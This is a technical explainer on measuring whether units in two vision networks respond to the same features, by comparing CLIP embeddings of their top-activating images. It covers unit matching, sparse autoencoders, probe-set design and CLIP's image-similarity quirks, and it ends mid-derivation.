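# CLIP embeddings as a measure of whether two networks' units respond to the same things

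## Units, top-activating images and CLIP embeddings

Vision networks, which are neural networks that process images, contain thousands of internal units, and some of these respond to things a person can name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads seen from any angle. Suppose that a second network, trained separately, also has a unit with dogs among the images that activate it most strongly. The two units may still respond to different things, because the second might respond to fur, to any animal on grass, or to both dogs and mops.

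One way to measure whether two units respond to the same things is to collect the images that activate each unit most strongly, convert each image into a vector with CLIP (a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions), and compute how closely the two sets of vectors agree in direction. A high score is evidence that the two units' strongest images show the same kind of thing. The calculation leaves out images that activate the units weakly, so the score gives no direct information about them.

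A person could compare the two sets of images by eye for a single pair of units, but large networks have too many pairs to check this way. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision models with between 40,000 and 600,000 neurons each. Two models with 40,000 neurons each have 1.6 billion possible pairs.

Whether two networks' units respond to the same things matters for the wider claim that analogous features form in different models. Olah and colleagues call this claim universality and describe it as speculative. The evidence so far is mixed, so each pair of networks needs its own check. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found a shared core of features, along with rarer ones that appeared in one network and not in another.

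### Units and their activations

A unit is one scalar output inside a network, and its activation on an image is the number which that output takes when the image passes through. In a Transformer, the architecture behind many recent vision models, the usual candidates are the neurons of the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers. Each such neuron takes a vector $h$ from earlier in the network, weights its entries, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function:

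$$a = \phi(w \cdot h + b)$$

With $h = (1, 2)$, $w = (0.5, 1)$, $b = -1$ and a $\phi$ that replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation is $0.5 + 2 - 1 = 1.5$. With $b = -3$, the sum would be $-0.5$, so the activation would be zero.

Many units produce more than one number per image. A convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position, so in the networks of Li and colleagues, each of the 96 channels in the first layer produces a 55 × 55 grid of values per image. Each of the 4,096 units in a later, fully connected layer produces only one value. A vision Transformer cuts the image into patches, and each neuron produces one value per patch. Ranking images requires one number per image, so a unit's values first have to be reduced to one, for instance by taking their maximum.

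### Top-activating images

The probe set is the set of images given to both networks. A unit's top-activating images are the *k* images in the probe set that produce its highest activations.

Suppose the probe set has five images and *k* = 2. If a unit in the first network has activations 0.2, 3.1, 0.0, 2.4 and 0.9, its top-activating images are the second and the fourth. If a unit in the other network has activations 5, 40, 1, 3 and 38, its top-activating images are the second and the fifth. The difference in scale between the two units doesn't matter, because the images are selected only by their order within each unit. Real probe sets are far bigger. Twenty images out of 50,000 are 0.04 percent of the set, so they show only how a unit behaves at its highest activations.

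Looking at a unit's top-activating images is a standard way to interpret it. OpenAI did this with CLIP's own neurons and found, among others, a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. These images share a theme but almost no pixels, so comparing raw pixels would miss the connection. This is why the images are passed through another network first.

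That extra network is sometimes unnecessary with artificial images. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) used 500 synthetic pictures, each containing one to five objects with known shapes, colours and positions. It ranked the pictures by a neuron's activation, kept the top *k*, and counted how often each known attribute occurred among them. A neuron is selective if its counts are concentrated on a few attributes. Photographs rarely come with a complete list of their contents, so their attributes usually can't be counted this way. An embedding, the vector that an image encoder assigns to an image, is used instead of the list.

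### Why the units have no shared numbering

Unit 12 in one network does not correspond to unit 12 in the other, even when the two networks have the same architecture and training data. Li and colleagues point out that reordering the units in a layer, along with their outgoing weights, gives an equivalent network. The next layer adds up weighted activations, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 96 units has about $10^{150}$ such orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one a training run produces.

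Li and colleagues trained four networks from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy on the same validation images. These accuracies don't show which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. Matching units is harder across architectures, because layers differ in size and number. Any comparison therefore needs a rule for pairing units, such as choosing those whose activations correlate most strongly over the same images.

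A unit may also have no single partner in the other network. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The top-activating images of such a unit can fall into separate groups, and a unit in another network that responds only to cat faces would match just one of them.

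Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate such mixtures. An SAE is trained to encode a layer's activation vector $v$ as a larger set of latents $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (v - b))$, few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct $v$ from them. In the simplest version that *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents. The aim is for each latent to represent one feature. Each latent has a single value per input, so one can treat it as a unit and collect its top-activating images in the same way.

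### Cosine similarity

Once every image has an embedding, the comparison needs a measure of how alike two embeddings are. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which compares parts of networks through embeddings, uses the standard formula:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

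For $x = (1, 2, 2)$ and $y = (2, 1, 2)$, the dot product is $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$. Both vectors have length 3, so their cosine similarity is $8/9$, or about 0.89. Doubling $y$ does not change the similarity, which depends only on direction. Replacing $y$ with $(2, 1, -2)$ makes both the dot product and the similarity zero. Cosine similarity ranges from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. The same calculation applies to CLIP embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

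### CLIP's training objective

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same length, so one can compare an image with a text directly. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption but found this inefficient, so they switched to the easier task of matching the *N* images in a batch with their *N* texts.

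A batch of *N* pairs allows $N^2$ combinations of image and text, of which *N* are correct. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch set 32,768 correct combinations against more than a billion wrong ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct combinations and lowers that of the others. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image *i* and $y_i$ for the embedding of its text, both scaled to length one. The loss, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it out, is then:

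$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \log \frac{e^{t\, x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\, x_i \cdot y_j}} + \log \frac{e^{t\, x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\, x_j \cdot y_i}} \right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image *i*, out of all texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text *i*. The number $t$, which training also adjusts, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

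In a batch of two pairs with $t = 10$, if an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, the first fraction is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^1)$, or 0.88. If both similarities were 0.3, it would be 0.5. The fraction depends only on the gap between the similarities. At $t = 100$, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed, the same gap of 0.2 puts the fraction within about two billionths of 1. An image can therefore satisfy the objective almost perfectly with a similarity of only 0.3 to its own caption.

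### Why images with similar captions end up close together

Every product in CLIP's loss is between an image vector and a text vector, so training can bring images closer together only through the texts.

Suppose two photographs both have the caption "a dog on a beach". The text encoder gives the two captions the same vector $y$, so training moves both image vectors towards $y$ and away from the same unrelated captions. If both images reach a similarity of $c$ with $y$, for $c$ between 0 and 1, their similarity with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.9$, this minimum is 0.62. But the training objective also allows $c = 0.3$, where the minimum is −0.82 and rules out almost nothing, so the bound alone can't explain why the two image vectors end up similar.

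Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) give a stronger argument in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*. They analyse a variant of CLIP's loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart with a squared penalty instead of the logarithm. They prove that the best possible image embeddings for this variant are the same, up to scaling and rotation, as those for a loss that compares images with images. This second loss forms a matching pair by picking a text at random and then drawing two images that go with it. In their example, the words "funny dog" link three pictures of dogs that differ greatly in pose and style.

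A rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, but "up to scaling" in the theorem allows each axis to be stretched by a different factor, which can change the similarities. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have similarity 0, but stretching the first axis threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have similarity 0.8. The theorem therefore explains which images the objective links, but does not determine the cosine similarity of a given pair.

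*Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with CLIP's own loss amounts to spectral clustering on a graph that links each training image to the texts it is paired with. Spectral clustering places objects near each other when many links connect them, so CLIP tends to place photographs close together if they are paired with the same text or with texts that lie close together.

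Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence too. They trained two models with the same architecture and dataset, one using CLIP's method and the other using SimCLR, which uses no text and learns to match two distorted copies of the same image. On 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, their index of average similarity between images of the same class was 1.322 for CLIP and 1.072 for SimCLR. The index exceeds 1, so it is not a plain cosine similarity, but the direction of the difference fits the theory.

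### Comparing images with images

CLIP was trained to compare images with texts. It can classify a photograph, for example, by embedding the candidate class names with the text encoder and picking the name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Comparing two units uses only the image encoder, because it compares images with other images. The loss trained this kind of comparison only as a by-product of matching images with texts, which is one source of the weaknesses in CLIP's image space.

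*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes both uses: searching a network for the components closest to a given concept, which can be text, and comparing two whole networks by the similarity of their components' embeddings. A search result, such as a component that lies close to the word "dog", does not show that image-to-image similarities are reliable.

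A study can also use CLIP both as the network whose units it examines and as the encoder that compares the images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* examines units in CLIP but measures the similarity of the images that activate them mainly with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that a score of this type depends strongly on the encoder used to compute it.

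### The procedure in outline

1. Feed the same probe set to both networks and record the activation of every unit on every image.
2. Pair a unit in the first network with a unit in the second.
3. For each of the two units, keep the *k* images with the highest activation.
4. Pass these images through the image encoder and scale each embedding to length one.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each image of the first unit and each image of the second, and average the results. This average is the cross-similarity; with *k* = 20 it covers 400 comparisons.
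6. Set the cross-similarity against the average for randomly drawn probe images and against the similarity within each unit's own set, then test the resulting score against human judgements and the units' recorded activations.

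## Pairing the units and collecting their images

Pairing units by index works only when one network derives from the other. Fine-tuning, for example, starts from a copy of an existing network, so unit 12 after training naturally pairs with unit 12 before it. Comparing the two shows whether training changed what the unit responds to. A low score does not mean that the network has lost the feature, because training may have moved it to another unit.

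Networks that started from different random weights need another way to pair their units. If they have the same architecture, researchers can pair the units by their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a way to do this without images, by reordering one network's units until its weights match the other's as closely as possible. Weights do not line up like this across architectures, so most comparisons pair units by their activations.

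### Response correlation

Suppose both networks process the same $M$ images. Write $x_i(m)$ for the activation of unit $i$ in the first network on image $m$, and $y_j(m)$ for that of unit $j$ in the second. Their response correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{x_i(m) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \cdot \frac{y_j(m) - \nu_j}{\tau_j}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$'s activations, and $\nu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are those of unit $j$. The two units in the earlier five-image example had activations 0.2, 3.1, 0.0, 2.4, 0.9 and 5, 40, 1, 3, 38. Their response correlation is 0.48. Multiplying all of one unit's activations by ten would leave it unchanged.

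When units have a value at every image position, each position can count as a separate observation, which makes the comparison stricter. Li and colleagues computed correlations this way for convolutional layers. If one unit responds to dogs and another to the lawns under them, the two may correlate well across whole images but poorly across positions. When two networks divide the image into grids of different sizes, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) enlarges the smaller grid of activations to match the larger before comparing them.

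Correlation captures only linear relationships. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures how much information one unit's activation provides about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so correlation, the simpler measure, seems adequate for pairing.

### From correlations to pairs

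The same correlations can produce different pairs, depending on the rule. Take two networks with three units each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The simplest rule gives each unit in the first network its most correlated partner in the second:

$$j^*(i) = \arg\max_j \, r_{ij}$$

The rule pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, leaving B3 without a partner. A3 gets a partner even though its best correlation is only 0.40, because the rule assigns one to every A unit.

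Weak partners are common. Li and colleagues counted the units in one network that had no partner above 0.5 in a second network with the same architecture and training data. The share was 17 percent in the first convolutional layer, 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth. A CLIP score averaged over all units in the fourth layer would come mostly from pairs whose responses agree only weakly.

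One-to-one assignment uses every unit exactly once. It searches for the ordering $\pi$ of the second network's units with the highest total correlation:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} r_{i,\pi(i)}$$

In the table, the best assignment is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.00. This splits up A1 and B1, the most correlated pair, because A2 has no good partner other than B1. Li and colleagues give a similar example in which one network has six units for human faces and the other has five. The sixth unit ends up with an almost unrelated partner, and their low CLIP score would be due more to the one-to-one matching rule than to the unit itself.

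Mutual nearest neighbours are stricter about which pairs to keep. A pair $(i, j)$ survives only if $j$ is among the $K$ units most correlated with $i$, and $i$ is among the $K$ units most correlated with $j$:

$$j \in \text{top}_K(i) \quad \text{and} \quad i \in \text{top}_K(j)$$

With $K = 1$, only the pair A1 and B1 remains. A3 and B3 are not paired because, although A3 is the closest unit to B3, B2 is closer to A3 than B3 is. With $K = 2$, five pairs remain. Because this rule drops units without a clear partner, it will usually produce higher CLIP scores than the other rules on the same networks. Any such score should be reported with the share of units it covers.

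### Layers of different sizes

One-to-one assignment needs equal numbers of units. The highest-correlation rule does not, but it favours large layers, since a larger layer offers more candidates. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a rule that divides each unit's weight among several partners:

$$s = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \, r_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y}, \quad P_{ij} \ge 0$$

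Here $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of units in the two layers, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair $(i, j)$. All units within a layer carry equal weight, and the weights of all pairs sum to one. When the layers are the same size, the best solution is again a one-to-one assignment.

Khosla and Williams illustrate the difference with two networks, X and Y, of three units each, and a third network, Z, that contains a copy of all six units. Under the highest-correlation rule, X and Y both match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other. Under soft matching, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can be assigned only 1/6. The other 1/6 goes to a unit with correlation zero, so X and Z score 0.5.

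*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) treats the weights $P_{ij}$ as probabilities, so the score is the expected correlation of a randomly drawn pair. The same weights could be used to compute a weighted average of the pairs' CLIP cross-similarities.

Soft matching still forces every unit to have partners. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, allow some units to stay unmatched. They report that the images that excite units most were similar for highly matched units and diverged for unmatched ones, so agreement in responses tends to go with agreement in top images.

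All of these rules require choosing which layers to compare. Comparing layers at the same depth makes sense for two copies of one architecture, but networks of different depths have no fixed correspondence between their layers. *Rosetta Neurons* searches across all layers. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) runs soft matching on every pair of layers, then uses the results to decide which layers belong together.

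A unit in one network sometimes corresponds to a group of units in the other. Li and colleagues predicted each first-layer unit in one network from the units of another, using a penalty to keep the number of predictors small, and needed 4.7 units on average. Comparing single pairs misses these matches. But in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested whether groups of neurons in two networks span the same space of responses, and found low similarity in most convolutional layers.

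### Rosetta neurons and model size

*Rosetta Neurons* applied mutual nearest neighbours to eight vision models, including image classifiers, CLIP and several image generators. It matched each generator with the other models on 1,600 images that the generator had produced, with $K = 5$. After merging units that responded alike, it typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as faces, edges and colours.

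The 2026 study of neuron populations by Dravid and colleagues, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, used the same method with a stricter rule, $K = 1$. It compared vision models of roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each comparison paired a diffusion model, which generates images, with a model trained to represent them, such as OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) or DINOv2. The probe set was 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

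The number of matched neurons $R$ grew with the average number of neurons $x$ in the two models as a power law:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, increasing the number of neurons from 40,000 to 600,000 (a factor of 15) multiplies the number of matches by about 5, so the matched share falls to about a third of what it was.

Chance explains few of these matches. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' inputs no longer lined up, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also produced few matches. Raising $K$ admitted more pairs but left the exponent in a similar range. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was an exception. Its match counts did not rise steadily with model size, possibly because its training constrains the intermediate layers.

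Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. If a feature's importance falls with its rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, the number of features clean enough to recur across networks grows as $x^{1/\beta}$. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that differ between networks.

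This model predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow. The researchers tested this by showing GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, the top 20 images for each sampled neuron and asking whether a single visual feature explained them. As model size increased, the share of neurons with a single feature rose among matched neurons and fell among the others. Because matched neurons are unusually likely to have a single feature, a high CLIP score for them is weak evidence about the rest of the network, and the difference between matched and unmatched neurons grows with model size.

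### Splitting the probe set

Choosing pairs of units by correlation and then comparing their top images from the same probe set is partly circular. Correlated units have activations that rise on the same images, so their top images will tend to overlap.

Some of this agreement can be due to chance. For unrelated units with roughly bell-shaped activations, $r$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{M}$. With $M = 400$ images, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the highest $r$ among 40,000 such candidates would typically be about 4.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.21. With 25,000 images, it would be only about 0.03. Units that are inactive on most images can have larger values of $r$ by chance, because a single image on which both are active can dominate the sum.

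The remedy is to match units on one half of the probe set and collect their top images from the other half, because a coincidence in the first half would recur in the second only by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) applies the same principle to the highest-correlation rule, choosing partners on one set of images and measuring the correlations on another.

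Splitting removes the luck, but two units that respond to the same thing will still share top images in the second half. This overlap is evidence of agreement, but it doesn't depend on CLIP, because an image has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself under any encoder. It also inflates the self-versus-cross ratio. Dividing the second half again and drawing each unit's images from a different part removes the overlap, so that every comparison is between two different images.

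Splitting the image set between the two steps leaves fewer images for each. In one pairing of a diffusion model with OpenCLIP, Dravid and colleagues found that the set of matches stabilised only as the number of images approached 50,000. It is therefore better to add images for the second step than to halve a set that is barely large enough for matching. The images kept out of the matching can also be used later to compute response correlation as a check on the finished score.

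### Neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents

Two networks can contain exactly the same features and still have poorly correlated neurons, because each network may mix the features differently. Longon and colleagues work out how much this lowers the correlation. Assume that the features $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of one. Suppose that a neuron in the first network responds only to $z_1$, while a neuron in the second mixes three features equally:

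$$x = z_1, \qquad y = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + z_3}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

With $n$ features in the mixture, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. By this calculation, a pure neuron would fall below Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 whenever its best partner mixed more than four features equally. The other network may therefore have represented the features of some units they counted as having no partner.

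Mixing features within neurons lowers the correlation between paired neurons, even when both networks mix to the same degree. If one neuron combines features 1 and 2 in equal parts and its best partner in the other network combines features 2 and 3 in equal parts, their correlation is 0.5 because they share one of their two features.

The CLIP score also falls. If the three features in $y$ rarely occur together, only about a third of $y$'s top images will resemble those of $x$. If the similarity is 0.8 for that third of the comparisons and 0.5 for the rest, the cross-similarity is 0.6.

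Sparse autoencoders can undo the mixing before pairing. Longon and colleagues first tested this on small artificial networks whose true features they knew. They generated data with 64 features, each active 10 percent of the time, and trained pairs of networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to reconstruct them. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. Even for features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's mixture had a correlation below 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the other network.

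The researchers then trained an SAE on each network and ran soft matching on the latents instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. At 32, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features, it approached the ideal value of 1. At 8 neurons the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

Results on real networks depended on the layer. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s (convolutional networks) and pairs of ViT-B/16s (vision Transformers) on ImageNet, and compared them on 50,000 validation images. In the Transformer, latents scored higher than neurons at both depths tested, and the gain was larger in the deeper layer. In ResNet50, latents scored higher in the deep layer but lower in the intermediate one, possibly because intermediate layers mix features less, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefit.

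These results favour latents in deep layers, but they do not prove that unmixing caused the gain. Real networks have no list of true features to check against, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might construct new representations instead of recovering existing ones. In their regression tests, predicting one network's latents from the other's usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, which they attribute to errors accumulating over two SAEs.

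A low score between latents can reflect differences between the SAEs as well as between the networks. Comparing the latents of two SAEs trained on the same layer of one network gives a baseline. If those latents match poorly, a poor match between networks is only weak evidence that the networks differ.

### The probe set

Top-activating images can only show what the probe set contains. If a unit responds to both dogs and mops but the set has no mops, the unit will look as if it responds only to dogs, and its score with a unit that really does will be too high. If the set is mostly dogs, nearly every unit's top images will include dogs, which raises the similarity of unrelated units and brings the random baseline closer to the scores of true matches.

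A diffusion model has activations only while it generates an image, so Dravid and colleagues had to use generated images for comparisons that included one. To estimate the effect, they matched OpenCLIP's units with DINOv2's twice, once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set yielded about 93 percent as many matches as the real set, and roughly 80 percent of all matches found with either set were found with both. If real images gave 1,000 matches, generated ones would give about 930, and about 860 would appear in both.

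### Reducing an image to one activation

The images that rank highest for a unit depend on how its values are reduced to one number per image. A vision Transformer that cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 values per neuron for each image. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one patch of the first image and zero on the rest, and 0.5 on every patch of the second. The first image ranks higher by maximum (10 against 0.5), but the second ranks higher by mean (0.5 against 0.05).

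The maximum therefore favours small, distinctive objects, and the mean favours textures, backgrounds and objects that fill the frame. Dravid and colleagues match neurons position by position but rank images by the mean. Either choice can work if it is the same for both networks. If one network's images are ranked by the maximum and the other's by the mean, two identical units can get different images and a low score.

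### How many images to keep

A small *k* makes units look purer than they are. Dravid and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.4 using 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 top images per neuron. As the number of images grew, the share of neurons that seemed to have a single feature fell, and it began to level off at around 20, the number they adopted. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same, so comparisons between groups of units are less sensitive to *k* than the absolute values.

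A unit's top 20 images do not fully show what it responds to. In one test, GPT-5.4 was given a neuron's top 20 images and had to pick out the next five from a set that also contained five images from the bottom half of the ranking. It classified 79 percent of the images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and missed about 30 percent of those that activated the neuron.

The probe set also limits how large *k* can be. A set of 50,000 images spread over 1,000 classes has 50 images per class, and half of it has about 25. For a unit that responds to only one class, *k* = 20 fits within the half, but *k* = 50 would add about 25 images from other classes and lower the score. SAE latents can run short of images even at *k* = 20 because they are rarely active. If a latent is active on only eight images, the other twelve places go to images with zero activation, in arbitrary order. It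 is better to keep only images with a positive activation and exclude latents that have too few.

### Near-duplicates

Large image collections often contain several versions of the same picture, such as consecutive video frames or copies at different sizes. Suppose two units each have 20 top images, and ten images in each set come from the same video. Then 100 of the 400 comparisons between the sets have a similarity close to 1. If the others average 0.6, this one video raises the cross-similarity to about 0.7. When only one unit has the duplicates, they raise its self-similarity instead.

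Splitting the probe set at random does not solve this, because versions of the same picture can land in different parts. It is safer to remove near-duplicates before splitting, or to keep each group of them in the same part.

### Cropping to the region that drives the unit

The embedding of a whole photograph reflects the whole scene. If one unit responds to dogs' faces and another to grass, both may have photographs of dogs on lawns as their top images, and embeddings of the full photographs would make the units look alike. Cropping each photograph to the region with the highest activation separates them, because one set would then show faces and the other grass. Li and colleagues illustrate their units with such crops.

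In a convolutional network, each activation depends on a fixed window of the input, so a crop can include everything that affects the activation. In early layers, this window may be too small for CLIP. First-layer units in AlexNet, which Li and colleagues based their networks on, cover 11 × 11 pixels. A common version of CLIP takes 224 × 224 pixel images, so each side of the crop must be enlarged about twentyfold, and the blurred result looks little like CLIP's training images. Such crops may resemble each other mainly because they are blurred, so the random baseline should use crops of the same size.

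In a Vision Transformer, attention layers let every patch draw on the entire image, so the crop may omit part of what caused the unit's activation. One test is to feed the crop back into the network. If the activation drops sharply, the crop has left out something that mattered, and a larger region is needed.

### Natural and synthesised images

Features can occur together in photographs, which can leave it unclear which of them a unit responds to. *Rosetta Neurons* addresses this by synthesising images for a matched pair of units, one of them in an image generator. An optimiser starts from a random input to the generator and adjusts it until the generator's unit is active in the same places as its partner was on a chosen photograph. Repeating this from several starting points gives images that share this response but vary in other ways. For one pair, the photographs left it unclear whether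 the shared feature was the colour red or a hat, and the synthesised images showed that it was the colour.

In a CLIP comparison, synthesised images reduce the similarity that comes from scenery alone. But they carry the generator's style, which can also make the images of unrelated units look alike. Both units therefore need images of the same kind, and the random baseline has to come from the same generator. Comparing a score from synthesised images with a baseline from photographs would mix the effect of the units with the effect of the style.

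## Choosing the image encoder

The image encoder determines which differences between the collected images affect the score. If it places all photographs of dogs close together, a unit that responds to fur and a unit that responds to dogs' faces can look alike. Two units that respond to the same red packaging can look different if the encoder separates images by the words printed on them. Someone reading the score could mistake either error for a fact about the units.

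### The cone effect

CLIP's image embeddings lie in a narrow cone around a common average direction, so even unrelated images tend to have a positive cosine similarity. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a similarity near zero. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The average similarity was about 0.3 both between two images and between two captions. Between images and captions it was close to zero, so images and texts occupy separate cones.

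A similarity of 0.4 between two photographs is therefore only slightly above what unrelated photographs get. The length of the average embedding shows how narrow the cone is. If $\mu$ is the mean of $n$ embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of length one, then

$$\|\mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_i \cdot x_j$$

The right-hand side is the average similarity over all pairs, including each image paired with itself, though these self-pairs hardly matter when $n$ is large. An average of 0.3 means that $\mu$ has length 0.55. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the length of $\mu$ would be close to zero.

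Mean-centring subtracts $\mu$ from every embedding before computing the similarity:

$$\cos_{\mu}(x, y) = \frac{(x - \mu) \cdot (y - \mu)}{\|x - \mu\| \, \|y - \mu\|}$$

When Bhalla and colleagues did this, separately for images and texts, all the averages fell to zero. For two images that are each as close to the mean as a typical image, so that $x \cdot \mu = y \cdot \mu = 0.3$, a similarity of $s$ becomes $(s - 0.3)/0.7$. A score of 0.3 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes 0.43, and 1 stays 1. The order of the scores doesn't change in this case, nor would it change if we subtracted a random baseline from the finished score.

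Centring can change the order of pairs ranked by similarity when some images lie closer to the mean than others. Suppose two bland photographs each have a dot product of 0.4 with $\mu$ and a similarity of 0.5 with each other, while for two unusual photographs these values are 0.2 and 0.4. The bland pair scores higher before centring. After centring it scores 0 and the unusual pair scores 0.33, because everything the bland photographs shared was common to photographs in general.

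Centring seems to remove little of interest when the mean comes from a varied collection of images. Bhalla and colleagues expressed the mean embedding of such a collection as a combination of words, and the words with the most weight included "flickr", "posed" and "pics". If a probe set consists mostly of dogs, however, its mean will contain much of what dogs have in common, and subtracting it will make dog photographs look less alike. It is safer to compute the mean on a large, varied set and use the same mean for both units. For synthesised images, that set, like the random baseline, should come from the same generator.

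### The dispute over image-to-image similarity

CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, and some researchers conclude that its image-to-image similarities are unreliable. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, call the problem intra-modal misalignment. They argue that the loss controls how far an image lies from its caption, but not in which direction. As calculated earlier, two images can fit the same caption equally well and still lie far apart. A photograph of a dog could then lie closer to a photograph of a cat than to one of another dog.

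To test this, Mistretta and colleagues searched collections for images of the same class as a query image, in two ways. The direct search compared the query's embedding with those of the other images. The indirect search first replaced the query's embedding with an output of the text encoder. To produce that output, an optimiser adjusted an invented word after "a photo of" until the text encoder's output was as close as possible to the query's embedding. The output contains no information about the image that the original embedding lacked. If the indirect search works better, the researchers argue, the reason must be that CLIP's training prepared the model to compare texts with images.

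The indirect search worked better. On 15 datasets, it raised mean average precision, which measures how highly a search ranks the right images, from 39.2 to 41.2 percent for a small CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 percent for a larger one. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues trained with a loss computed separately for each image–text pair, gained 2.8 points.

Two controls support their explanation. When Mistretta and colleagues used the replaced embeddings to classify images by class name, a task that normally compares images with texts, the small model's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 56.4 percent. So the replacement does not improve embeddings in general. They also tried SLIP, which adds SimCLR's image-to-image loss to CLIP's loss. With SLIP, the indirect search improved results only from 35.1 to 35.3 percent.

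Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the geometric argument and the interpretation of the experiments. They point out that training compares each image with many texts, and that similarities to enough texts determine the image's position. In two dimensions, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to the text vector (1, 0). Its embedding could be (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), and these two candidates have a similarity of only 0.28. A second text vector, (0.6, 0.8), settles the matter: if the image's similarity to it is 0.96, only (0.8, 0.6) fits. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ suitable texts are enough:

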